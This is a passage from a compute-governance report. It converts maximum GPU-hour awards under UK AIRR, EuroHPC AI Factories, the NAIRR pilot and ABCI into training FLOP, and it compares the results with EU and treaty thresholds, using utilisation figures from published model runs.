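### How many GPU-hours reach the thresholds

For an H100, H200 or GH200, utilisation changes the number of GPU-hours needed as follows:

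| Utilisation | FLOP per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | GPU-hours for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (peak) | 3.6 x 10^18 | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 50% (Commission's examples) | 1.8 x 10^18 | 5.6 million | 56 million |
| 40% (standard rate) | 1.4 x 10^18 | 7.0 million | 70 million |
| 30% | 1.1 x 10^18 | 9.4 million | 94 million |
| 20% | 7.1 x 10^17 | 14 million | 140 million |

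The peak row shows that 16-bit training needs at least 2.8 million H100-class GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. For 8-bit training, the minimum is about 1.4 million, which happens to be the most a project could request in the UK's 2026 open access call. A project with the maximum award would have to run every chip at peak 8-bit speed for every second of the award to get close to the EU's threshold, and no real run comes near that level of use.

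### Runs that published both numbers

Several developers have published both GPU-hours and either training FLOP or enough detail to calculate it, so we can check whether 40% is a reasonable assumption. It is rather high for public supercomputers.

Apertus 70B is the best test of this conversion, because its developers trained it on a public machine with H100-class chips and described the run in detail. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate, by counting operations in the model's architecture, that training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 x 10^24 FLOP. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, which would yield about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP at a GH200's peak speed, so the run achieved about 32% of peak.

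The published speed gives almost the same answer. Dividing the training compute by the number of tokens gives about 4.5 x 10^11 FLOP per token. At 723 tokens per second, each chip performed about 325 TFLOP/s, or 33% of its peak.

The 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime, early performance problems and the time spent loading the model. The team estimates that repeating the run with realistic overheads would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours and lowers utilisation to 21%. The team's energy estimate of 5 gigawatt-hours, at 560 watts per chip, implies a similar total of about 8.9 million.

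Applying the standard rate to an award of 8.8 million GPU-hours would give an estimate of 1.26 x 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, but the training compute of the resulting model would be a third below the threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows the utilisation that a commercial developer achieved with well-tuned software. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same 16-bit speed but slower connections between chips. That is consistent with the 2,048-GPU cluster that the JRC cites running for about 57 days. The model used about 37 billion active parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula gives about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 33% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic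 in 8-bit, and utilisation would be about 17% of the 8-bit peak.

Smaller runs differ more from the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours for a language model, mostly on A100s, with measured utilisation averaging 21% and reaching at most 31%. The developers calculated 5.7 x 10^22 FLOP, which fits the formula. At 50% utilisation, the same hours would give about 1.35 x 10^23 FLOP, putting the model above the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models instead of below it.

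Lucie 7B, an open French model, is an extreme case. Its developers used 574,564 H100 hours on Jean Zay over about three months and trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 9.7 x 10^22 FLOP, or 5% of what the chips could have delivered. Converting the hours at the standard rate would give 8.2 x 10^23 FLOP. The published figures don't explain the gap, but the hours may include tests or restarts, or the software may have been slow.

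| Run | Chip | GPU-hours | Training FLOP | Implied share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, main run | GH200 | about 6 million | 6.7 x 10^24 | 32% |
| Apertus 70B, repeat with overheads | GH200 | 8.8 million | 6.7 x 10^24 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | about 2.8 million | 3.3 x 10^24 | 33% |
| EngGPT2 | Mostly A100 | about 250,000 | 5.7 x 10^22 | about 21% |
| Lucie 7B | H100 | 574,564 | 9.7 x 10^22 | 5% |

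Every run in the table achieved less than 40%. Five estimates from four models are a small sample, and unpublished commercial runs may achieve more. But these estimates suggest that the standard rate overstates what a public award produces, often by a quarter and sometimes by a factor of two or more.

The standard 40% rate probably overstates an award's true total, so if an award converts to less than 10^25 FLOP at that rate, it is safe to conclude that it falls short. If an award converts to slightly more than a threshold, the conversion isn't enough to conclude that the project would cross it. The risk of error is greatest at 10^23 FLOP, because many ordinary public awards are near that threshold.

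### Failed runs and experiments

Developers also spend GPU-hours on work that never becomes part of the final model, including work lost to hardware failures. The servers that trained Apertus failed every few hours on average, so the team saved a copy of the model every 250 training steps and restarted from the latest copy after each failure. Well-prepared teams lose little computing time to failures. The JRC cites an estimate that failures every three hours reduced the utilisation of Meta's Llama 3 run by only about 1%.

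Experiments also use GPU-hours. Developers test designs on small models, compare data mixtures and tune their software before the main run. Afterwards, they evaluate the model and may train it further. DeepSeek's 2.8 million hours cover only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs.

The EU's count excludes most of this overhead, so when a project spends part of an award on research, the size of the award is an upper limit on what it adds to a regulator's total. Projects may also use time on other machines, in which case the limit covers only the work done on the awarded machine.

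A project may also start from an existing model, as the Swiss team did for the next version of Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion, then fine-tuned both in several stages.

By the architecture formula, the continued pre-training took about 1 x 10^24 FLOP for the two models together. The EU's cumulative rule also counts the compute used for the larger model's first version, which brings that model's total to about 7.6 x 10^24 FLOP before any fine-tuning, or three-quarters of the threshold. Most of that total comes from the first version.

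### What happens when a program replaces its chips

When a program buys faster chips, the same ceiling in GPU-hours permits more training. ABCI illustrates this well because its operator has published the 16-bit speed of four generations, including the prototype. The table converts 1 million GPU-hours on each generation into training FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation.

| ABCI generation | Chip | Peak 16-bit speed per GPU (TFLOP/s) | FLOP from 1 million GPU-hours | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
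|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2017 | Nvidia P100 | 22 | 3.1 x 10^22 | 0.3% |
| ABCI 1.0, 2018 | Nvidia V100 | 126 | 1.8 x 10^23 | 1.8% |
| ABCI 2.0, 2021 | Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4.5 x 10^23 | 4.5% |
| ABCI 3.0, 2024 | Nvidia H200 | about 1,000 | 1.4 x 10^24 | 14% |

The most recent upgrade, from the A100 to the H200, multiplied the training compute available from the same GPU-hour allowance by about 3.2. On the A100, a project with 1 million GPU-hours could train a model with about 4.5 x 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the 10^24 threshold at which the strictest draft treaty would ban training. On the H200, the same project would exceed the threshold by about 40%, with no change to the program's rules or the treaty.

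The allowance in this example is hypothetical. When AIST moved to ABCI 3.0, it also relaxed some limits, including the number of servers a job can use, so the real increase for a large project may have been greater.

The UK is going through a similar change. The University of Cambridge's page on its AIRR machines, *Dawn*, lists both Dawn and the new Zenith under the same ceilings of 10,000 GPU-hours for Gateway projects and 20,000 for Rapid Access. At the standard rate, a company that spent all 20,000 Rapid Access hours on Dawn's Intel chips could perform about 2.4 x 10^22 FLOP, while on Zenith's AMD chips it could perform about 7.2 x 10^22, three times as much. The Zenith total is far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold but close to the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

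Zenith opened to early users in August 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* confirms that the system measures projects' compute in GPU-hours. A common tool for starting training jobs doesn't yet work across more than one Zenith server, so users who need more than eight GPUs have to start their jobs another way.

insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that the government announced a sixfold increase in the computing power of the whole Cambridge centre. That figure reflects the number of chips as well as their speed, so it can't be used to convert an award from GPU-hours into FLOP.

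A program could avoid this drift by setting its ceilings in FLOP or by reducing the hours whenever it installs a faster chip. Otherwise, anyone comparing its awards with a training threshold needs to know which chip the project used and when, and to redo the conversion after each upgrade.

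## Programs with a published maximum: the UK AI Research Resource and EuroHPC AI Factories

The UK and EuroHPC both publish the maximum GPU-hours a project can request, so anyone can calculate the most training compute one award could supply without knowing anything about the project. Isambard-AI and MareNostrum 5, the machines with the largest known maximums, both have H100-class chips, so the standard rate applies to them. Conversions for the other machines use the speeds of their own chips.

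### The UK's two standing routes

Gateway and Rapid Access take applications all year. Gateway is for researchers at universities, companies and other UK organisations, including first-time users of AI supercomputers and people who want to test their code before asking for more time. The Gateway version of UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers each project up to 10,000 GPU-hours on one of the two machines, to use within three months. That is about 1.4 x 10^22 FLOP, or 0.14% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Spread evenly over the three months, the hours would keep fewer than five GPUs busy.

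Officials review Gateway applications lightly and award hours every two weeks. If there aren't enough hours for all the good applications, they choose partly by lottery and give priority to people who have not used AIRR before.

Rapid Access is only for small and medium-sized companies registered in the UK. The Rapid Access version of UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers 20,000 GPU-hours, also for three months, and UKRI aims to give companies access within two weeks of applying. That is about 2.8 x 10^22 FLOP, or 0.28% of the threshold.

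A project on either route can ask once for 50% more GPU-hours if it has used more than 90% of its original award and has enough time left. This extension raises the maximums to 15,000 and 30,000 GPU-hours. UKRI checks again that the larger award complies with subsidy law.

The top-up makes no difference at the 10^25 threshold, but it can matter at 10^23, the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. A company with 30,000 hours on Isambard-AI could perform about 4.3 x 10^22 FLOP. In October 2026, UKRI replaced Dawn's Intel chips with Zenith's AMD chips on both routes. The same company could perform about 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP on Zenith at 40% utilisation. At 33% utilisation, the total would be about 9 x 10^22, just below the threshold.

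The Commission's default threshold for modifying a model of unknown training compute, about 3.3 x 10^22 FLOP, is easier to exceed. A Gateway project on Zenith could reach 3.6 x 10^22 FLOP with its basic 10,000 hours.

### The larger UK calls

UKRI has offered bigger awards through calls with a closing date and a shared budget. In order of size, these were the Innovator route, AI for Science and the AI open access call.

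UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* lists Innovator awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, to be used over six months, from a call budget of 2 million GPU-hours. The largest award converts to about 2.1 x 10^23 FLOP on Isambard-AI and 1.8 x 10^23 on Dawn, about 2% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold on either machine.

UKRI expected applicants for an Innovator award to have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award first. If they hadn't, it treated their first month as a trial and held back the full award until they had shown that their plans were feasible and would scale. One example it gave of such proof was using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. A project could therefore be listed as winning 150,000 hours while it had access to only a fraction of them.

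AI for Science was several times larger. A project could request between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI or Dawn for six months, from a total of 8 million, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. One million hours on Isambard-AI is about 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP, or 14% of the EU's threshold. Using those hours over six months would take about 230 chips running continuously, or 4% of the machine.

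In the call, UKRI invited research in fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and medicine, as well as projects to develop new AI models for automated scientific discovery. An award of this size could take a project past 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. A fusion group that used the same hours for simulations and many small models would not come near a training run of that size, but a list of awards would not show the difference.

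The AI open access call of 2026 appears to have replaced both the Innovator and AI for Science calls. Its minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours matches Innovator's, and its maximum of 1.4 million is 40% above that of AI for Science. The UK government says the Innovator call previously covered the new call's strand on AI for scientific discovery. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists the open access call with Gateway and Rapid Access, but neither of the older calls. The new call covered only Isambard-AI, and projects could run for six or twelve months, starting no earlier than 24 August 2026.

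The largest open access award converts as follows:

1,400,000 GPU-hours x 3,600 seconds x 989 x 10^12 FLOP/s x 0.4 = 2.0 x 10^24 FLOP

That is a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. At the 32% utilisation of the main Apertus run, the award yields 1.6 x 10^24 FLOP. Even at full 16-bit speed, it would yield 5 x 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold.

A project that used all 1.4 million hours in six months would need about 320 chips running continuously. It may not be able to use its hours any faster, because UKRI sets usage quotas for winning projects to keep demand predictable and share the machine fairly. The quotas do not reduce a project's total hours, and UKRI's guidance does not give their size. UKRI and the business department can also pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

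### What companies have to contribute

Universities can receive the full award, but for companies the computing time counts as a subsidy, which the law limits to a share of the project's eligible costs. In the open access call, the limit for feasibility studies and industrial research was 70% for small companies and 60% for medium-sized ones. For experimental development, the stage closest to a commercial product, the limits were 45% and 35%. Companies had to pay the remaining costs themselves.

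The rule makes the largest awards expensive for a small company. Granted estimates the commercial value of EuroHPC's awards at about $3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, UKRI's maximum of 1.4 million hours would be worth $4.2 million. A small company doing experimental development would need a project costing about $9.3 million and would have to fund $5.1 million of it itself. For industrial research, the company's share would be $1.8 million. UKRI may use a different price, but a start-up would struggle to take up the maximum at any plausible price.

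Gateway has similar limits for companies, but 10,000 GPU-hours would be worth only about $30,000 at the same price.

### The Sovereign AI offer

The Sovereign AI offer is the only part of AIRR whose maximum award is unclear. The government began it with a pilot call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), which opened on 30 June 2025 and closed a week later. Applicants had to belong to a research group at a university or public research organisation. They proposed short projects in fundamental AI research, AI for biosciences, AI for materials discovery, or defence and national security, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals.

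The pilot call set no minimum or maximum in GPU-hours. Its criteria included a record of using GPUs for frontier AI research and some evidence that the applicant's organisation was held back by a lack of computing power, not expertise. These criteria favour groups that would know how to run a large training job.

By 2026 small and medium-sized companies could also apply for a Sovereign AI compute offer. The government told them to choose between that offer and the open access call, because it would not consider the same proposal through both.

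Without a ceiling, the only firm limit on a Sovereign AI award is the machine's capacity. About 15% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity would be enough for 10^25 FLOP. Nothing in the pilot call suggests that the government gave one group that much, and "short term" projects make it unlikely, but an inspector would need to see the award letters to rule it out.

### Typical UK awards

UKRI instructs Gateway applicants to request 10,000 GPU-hours and Rapid Access applicants to request 20,000. The median award on each of these two standing routes is therefore probably the maximum, unless officials often award less than requested.

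The three larger calls are harder to judge because UKRI published their terms before it chose any winners, and the terms give only a range for the mean award. If UKRI gave out the whole Innovator budget of 2 million GPU-hours, it must have made between 14 and 40 awards, with a mean of between 50,000 and about 143,000 GPU-hours. The AI for Science budget had room for between 8 and 40 awards, which puts the mean between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours.

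The mean award in the open access call could be anywhere from 50,000 to more than 1.3 million GPU-hours, a range almost too wide to be useful. The budget of 8 million GPU-hours could support 160 projects of the smallest size, or six if nearly all of them asked for the maximum. Calculating the mean requires the number of winners, and finding the median requires their individual awards.

### EuroHPC's routes for companies

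EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three routes for industry: Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. All three are open continuously, and companies choose among them mainly by how much computing time they need.

Playground is for newcomers and is first-come, first-served. A company can have access within two working days, once EuroHPC has checked that it is eligible and that its plan is technically workable. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) allows one, two or three months on a single machine. Slides from the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC list a fixed allocation of 5,000 GPU-hours. That is about 7 x 10^21 FLOP on MareNostrum 5's H100s and about 2 x 10^21 on Leonardo's A100s. Playground is the only route in either program with a ceiling below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval.

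Fast Lane is for companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. They can request between 10,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours for up to three months, and EuroHPC JU promises a decision within four working days. As with Playground, a project can use only one machine. The maximum award converts to 7.1 x 10^22 FLOP on Spain's MareNostrum 5, 2.7 x 10^22 on Finland's LUMI and 2.2 x 10^22 on Italy's Leonardo. A company that is free to choose could therefore get more than three times as much training compute from the same award on MareNostrum 5 as on Leonardo.

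Large Scale covers requests above 50,000 GPU-hours, the upper limit of Fast Lane. Applicants must show that their project is innovative and will have a large impact, and that they can use that much time. Proposals go through a technical check and peer review, with two cut-off dates a month and a decision within ten working days. Awards last three, six or twelve months.

On this route, EuroHPC sets two limits for each machine, one for the whole proposal and one for each month. A company can stay within the overall limit and still be unable to use all its hours in the time it has, because of the monthly limit. This appears to be the case with the published figures for MareNostrum 5.

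### The MareNostrum 5 maximum

The highest reported ceiling is 4,644,864 GPU-hours for one Large Scale proposal on MareNostrum 5. The figure comes from Granted's copy of the call, which Granted says it extracted from EuroHPC's official page. EuroHPC's own overview of the three routes says only that Large Scale is for projects needing more than 50,000 GPU-hours for at most a year. The figure is precise enough to have come from an official table, but it deserves less confidence than the UK's ceilings, which the government published itself.

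MareNostrum 5's maximum also conflicts with the Czech slides from autumn 2025, which give a Large Scale maximum of 2.4 million GPU-hours without tying it to a machine. EuroHPC may have raised the limit afterwards, or the slides may show a general cap that differed from MareNostrum 5's.

The second conflict is within the call text, which gives a monthly limit of 339,000 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5. Applicants must divide their total request by the monthly limit to find the shortest possible project length. The worked example for MareNostrum 5 gives twelve months, but 4,644,864 GPU-hours divided by 339,000 is 13.7 months.

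The rules don't allow a 13.7-month project. EuroHPC caps Large Scale awards at a year, and BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access*, from the Barcelona centre that hosts MareNostrum 5, lists project lengths of three, six or twelve months. A company that used its full monthly allowance for twelve months would get 4,068,000 GPU-hours, about 12% less than the stated maximum.

The stated maximum is exactly twelve times 387,072 GPU-hours, which is what 576 GPUs would deliver in 28 days. MareNostrum 5 has four GPUs in each server, so 576 GPUs would be 144 whole servers. EuroHPC may have calculated the overall maximum on that basis and later lowered the monthly limit to 339,000 GPU-hours without updating the total. This is a guess, but it would explain both the discrepancy and the example's answer of twelve months. Until EuroHPC corrects one of the numbers, 4.07 million GPU-hours is the safer estimate of what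 a company could use.

The choice among the three figures affects how close one award could come to the EU's threshold. TOP500's *MareNostrum 5 ACC* confirms that the GPUs are Nvidia H100s. The table shows the result at three levels of utilisation, and its last column gives the utilisation a project would need to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| Possible maximum | GPU-hours | FLOP at 20% | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 60% | Needed for 10^25 |
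|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech slides | 2,400,000 | 1.7 x 10^24 | 3.4 x 10^24 | 5.1 x 10^24 | 117% (impossible) |
| Twelve months at the monthly limit | 4,068,000 | 2.9 x 10^24 | 5.8 x 10^24 | 8.7 x 10^24 | 69% |
| Stated maximum | 4,644,864 | 3.3 x 10^24 | 6.6 x 10^24 | 9.9 x 10^24 | 60.5% |

The stated maximum would pass 10^25 FLOP only if the company kept the chips above about 60% of their peak speed for the whole award, including every test and restart. Sixty percent is the top of the JRC's usual range. At the 33% that DeepSeek-V3 reached, the award would provide about 5.5 x 10^24 FLOP.

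In 8-bit, the company would need only about 30% of the chips' peak to reach 10^25 FLOP, but at DeepSeek's 17% the total would be 5.6 x 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as before. A company with exceptionally good software might still reach 10^25, which is not conceivable under any other published maximum in the two programs' AI routes. With ordinary software, it would need almost 21 months at the monthly limit.

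A project that used the monthly limit of 339,000 GPU-hours evenly would occupy about 460 GPUs. RAMSES SNO (2025), a presentation on running a French astrophysics code on European machines, lists 1,120 GPU servers in MareNostrum 5, or 4,480 GPUs, so the project would take up about a tenth of them. If the operator allowed it to use every GPU at once, it would use up its monthly allowance in just over three days.

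In practice, few companies could have applied for this maximum in 2026. The copy of the call carries a notice that MareNostrum 5 and the GPU section of LUMI were unavailable for new awards because of exceptionally high demand. The notice directs applicants to other machines, including JUPITER, the German supercomputer, which has H100-class chips and its own limits. The 4.64 million limit applies to MareNostrum 5 and may not be the highest available through this route.

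### AI for Science, in node-hours

Academics, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects use a different route, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. Awards last six months. EuroHPC JU aims to provide access within a month of each cut-off date.

Sources differ by a factor of four on the size of these awards. The Czech slides give a range of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, while *Get access to services and infrastructure of the AI Factory*, from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, gives the same numbers as GPU-hours. Node-hours are almost certainly right, since EuroHPC's call uses them and one reported award is far above 90,000 GPU-hours. In *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, vantuan5644, a member of a winning team, reports receiving 60,000 node-hours on MeluXina in Luxembourg, which is 240,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node.

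The ceiling of 90,000 node-hours equals 360,000 GPU-hours on machines with four GPUs per node. That converts to about 5.1 x 10^23 FLOP on MareNostrum 5, or 5% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The total is about 2 x 10^23 FLOP on LUMI and about 1.6 x 10^23 on Leonardo or MeluXina.

All of these are above 10^23 FLOP. Even the smallest award on this route, 20,000 node-hours, converts to 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP on MareNostrum 5. A university group that used it to train one language model could be close to the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, but the same award on Leonardo would reach only about a third of that threshold.

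### Larger awards outside the AI Factory routes

EuroHPC also awards time through its scientific computing routes, which predate the AI Factories and have higher maximums. The Czech slides list Benchmark Access (200 to 2,500 node-hours) and Development Access (up to 4,500) for testing and preparing code. Regular Access allows up to 1.8 million node-hours over twelve months. Extreme Scale Access allows up to 3 million.

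Three million node-hours on servers with four H100s would be 12 million GPU-hours, or about 1.7 x 10^25 FLOP at the standard rate, 70% above the EU's threshold. But the 3 million covers all kinds of machines, including those without GPUs, and a call may offer much less GPU time. A table in the slides that links to the Regular Access call shows only 100,000 node-hours available on MareNostrum 5's GPU servers. That totals 400,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the Large Scale maximum for one company on the same machine.

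EuroHPC has nevertheless made very large awards to language-model projects. EuroLingua-GPT, which trains multilingual European models, received 8.8 million H100 GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 through Extreme Scale Access in 2024, according to the German science news service idw. That is about 1.25 x 10^25 FLOP. OpenEuroLLM (2025), another consortium building open European models, announced more than 10 million GPU-hours across four machines through a special arrangement, strategic access. EuroHPC JU (2025) reports that EuroHPC awarded 8 million GPU-hours to four companies in its first AI Grand Challenge, a competition for start-ups.

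EuroLingua-GPT had enough EuroHPC hours, at least on paper, for a 10^25 run at the standard rate. It used a route whose name doesn't mention AI, so an inspector who checked only the AI Factory routes would wrongly conclude that no EuroHPC project had enough.

### Typical EuroHPC awards

The best overall statistic for EuroHPC is the mean award, about 62,000 node-hours per project. *AI Factories Update* (Axner, 2026) reports that EuroHPC had awarded 145,161,896 node-hours to 2,334 projects since opening its machines to users in December 2021. The mean is very close to the one known AI for Science award on MeluXina.

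The match is probably a coincidence, because the mean covers projects of every kind, including many that used servers without GPUs. Those servers outnumber EuroHPC's GPU servers by about two to one. A few very large projects also raise the mean. One award at the Extreme Scale ceiling of 3 million node-hours uses as much time as 48 average projects, so the median is probably well below 62,000 node-hours.

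The mean still gives a rough upper bound. Even if every node-hour had come from a MareNostrum 5 server with four H100s, the average project would have received about 250,000 GPU-hours, enough for 3.5 x 10^23 FLOP, or 3.5% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. On servers with four A100s, the same hours would produce about 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP.

Among the AI awards, every Playground award is 5,000 GPU-hours. The median Fast Lane award must lie between 10,000 and 50,000. Calculating the median for Large Scale would require the hours awarded to each winning project. The minimum of 50,000 is a poor guide to that median because the maximum is at least 48 times larger.

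The MeluXina award is the only AI for Science award here with a known size. Its 240,000 A100 hours convert to about 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but only about 5.7 x 10^22 at the 21% that EngGPT2's developers averaged. An award of this size could therefore fall on either side of the Commission's 10^23 threshold, depending on how efficiently the team's software uses the GPUs.

Many projects will never train a general-purpose model. EuroHPC JU describes projects on a new kind of image generator, short-range weather forecasting in Norway, and simulations of the matter that forms when heavy atomic nuclei collide. IT4Innovations gives three examples of companies it has helped, all of which used LUMI. Puxano developed a model for designing protein structures, Fresh Labs built software that processes documents for work-permit applications, and Raute used machine vision to assess the quality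 of wood.

### The routes compared

The table lists the maximum award for each AI route, converted at 40% utilisation. All rows assume H100-class chips except the MeluXina award, which used A100s. The figures for Gateway and Rapid Access exclude the 50% top-up, and the Sovereign AI offer is missing because its pilot call did not specify an award size.

| Route | GPU-hours | Longest award | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
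|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | 7.1 x 10^21 | 0.07% |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 1.4 x 10^22 | 0.14% |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 2.8 x 10^22 | 0.28% |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 50,000 | 3 months | 7.1 x 10^22 | 0.7% |
| UK Innovator | 150,000 | 6 months | 2.1 x 10^23 | 2.1% |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, actual award on MeluXina | 240,000 | 6 months | 1.1 x 10^23 | 1.1% |
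| EuroHPC AI for Science, ceiling | 360,000 (90,000 node-hours) | 6 months | 5.1 x 10^23 | 5.1% |
| UK AI for Science | 1,000,000 | 6 months | 1.4 x 10^24 | 14% |
| UK AI open access call | 1,400,000 | 12 months | 2.0 x 10^24 | 20% |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, Czech slides | 2,400,000 | 12 months | 3.4 x 10^24 | 34% |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, MareNostrum 5 at the monthly limit | 4,068,000 | 12 months | 5.8 x 10^24 | 58% |
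| EuroHPC Large Scale, MareNostrum 5 stated maximum | 4,644,864 | 12 months | 6.6 x 10^24 | 66% |

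## Programs without a published maximum: the NAIRR pilot and ABCI

Neither the NAIRR pilot nor ABCI publishes a standing maximum for its largest projects, but both limit awards in other ways. In the NAIRR pilot, in the United States, reviewers judge how much computing a project needs, and a committee matches the request to machines with available time. At ABCI, in Japan, users pay for their hours with prepaid points, and the operator limits how many points a group can get and how many servers it can reserve.

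We have to estimate the largest possible award from the machines, the length of a project and the fees. Most routes come out well below 10^25 FLOP, but each program has one newer route that could reach it, at least in theory.

### How the NAIRR pilot decides the size of an award

The July 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's FAQ set no upper limit on requests for one machine or for several together. Applicants had to justify the amount in a proposal of no more than three pages. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for applicants, suggests using about one page for the calculation.

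At least two reviewers read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. They consider whether the approach is feasible, whether the team has relevant experience and whether the figures are consistent. The slides list failure to show readiness for the proposed scale as a common pitfall, and include a question about whether the team has worked at a similar scale before. An academic group that requested enough time for a 10^25 FLOP training run would struggle to show such experience, because very few have done anything close to it.

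Proposals that pass review go to a matching committee, which includes someone from every organisation that supplies machines. The committee may change the amount awarded or move the project to another machine, depending on the reviewers' advice and on what is available. According to the 2024 FAQ, if a good project needs more time than its chosen machine has free, it will go to other machines "to the extent possible".

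Projects must use their hours within 12 months, but they can apply for a supplement through a similar process. Michael and Middelkoop (2025) note in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* that one applicant may have several active projects at once. A single award may therefore understate a group's total compute, so an inspector would need to add up all of its awards.

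The pilot also has a start-up route for people who want to test their code or measure how much computing time they need. These projects use one machine for up to three months. Applicants submit an online form, with an optional one-page description, and reviewers decide within two weeks. Only full research requests are open-ended. Start-up awards have a ceiling, according to Michael and Middelkoop, though their slides don't give the amount.

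These arrangements seem to have continued after the NAIRR Operations Center was created in September 2026. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the same monthly cycle, three-page proposal and project lengths, about three months for a start-up project and twelve for a research project. It mentions no ceiling on research requests. Granted sells help with grant applications, so its summary is weaker evidence than NSF's own rules would be. The new center may still change the arrangements.

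### What the pilot's machines could supply

Voltage Park, which rents out GPUs, gave the pilot 1 million H100 GPU-hours, enough to run about 114 GPUs for a year (Voltage Park, *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025). The whole gift converts to about 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP at the standard rate, so a single project that received all of it would reach 14% of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

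The pilot was supporting more than 440 research projects at the time. Split equally, the gift would have given each project about 2,300 GPU-hours, or 3.2 x 10^21 FLOP, less than half of what EuroHPC offers a newcomer on its Playground route.

The government-funded machines are larger. Dahan and colleagues list five with H100-class chips: Vista in Texas (608 chips), DeltaAI in Illinois (456), Expanse in California (136), and Bridges-2 in Pennsylvania and Anvil in Indiana (80 each). A project with all of Vista for its full 12 months would get about 5.3 million GPU-hours, enough for 7.6 x 10^24 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, it would have to keep the chips at 53% of peak speed, near the top of the usual range for language models.

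Vista's capacity is therefore a rough physical limit for an ordinary award on a single government-funded machine, and the real limit must be much lower because other projects need time too. All five machines together could supply about 1.7 x 10^25 FLOP in a year, but a team would have to train one model across five states, over connections far slower than those inside a supercomputer. The FAQ also recommends choosing one machine unless a project specifically needs several, for example for distributed learning, in which training runs at several sites.

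The maximum award on a commercial cloud is harder to estimate. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park, and IBM and its partners as available, and Amazon, Google and Nvidia's DGX Cloud as paused. A cloud company has far more GPUs than Vista, so the size of its donation limits the award.

### Typical NAIRR requests

The NAIRR pilot lists its projects on its website with their abstracts and the resources they received. Ranking the awards by these numbers would be misleading because applicants calculate their needs in the provider's unit, which may be GPU-hours, node-hours, tokens, cloud credits or dollars.

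In a teaching example from Michael and Middelkoop, 150 students each need half an A100 for ten hours a week over two weeks on Jetstream2, a research cloud run by Indiana University. Jetstream2 charges 32 service units an hour for half an A100, so the class's 3,000 hours require 96,000 units. The request converts to about 6.7 x 10^20 FLOP. Mistaking the service units for hours on a full A100 would give 4.3 x 10^22 FLOP, which is 64 times too high.

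Their slides also include sample research requests, which show the scale the pilot's staff have in mind. These are teaching examples, so they don't establish what the pilot awards.

In one sample request, a team asks for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6 in Texas. At the sample's four A100s per node, that equals 72,000 GPU-hours, or about 3.2 x 10^22 FLOP, and would take up the machine's 48 A100s for two months. The slides criticise the request because the applicants justify it with earlier experiments that used one or two thousand GPU-hours, and the steps from those experiments to the request don't add up.

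The slides call another request excellent. It asks for 50,000 GPU-hours on Anvil and 25,000 hours on Voyager's AI accelerators. The applicants based these numbers on a plan for about 200 training runs, and their earlier work showed that each run takes roughly 500 hours on an A100. The total is equivalent to 100,000 A100 hours, or about 4.5 x 10^22 FLOP, but each run uses only about 2.2 x 10^20 FLOP. A regulator who assumed that the whole award went into one model would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 200.

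In a third sample, the applicants request no GPU time. They want about $16,000 worth of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o so that a public data service can answer its users' questions. Such an award would add to a new model's training compute only if the team trained the model on GPT-4o's answers.

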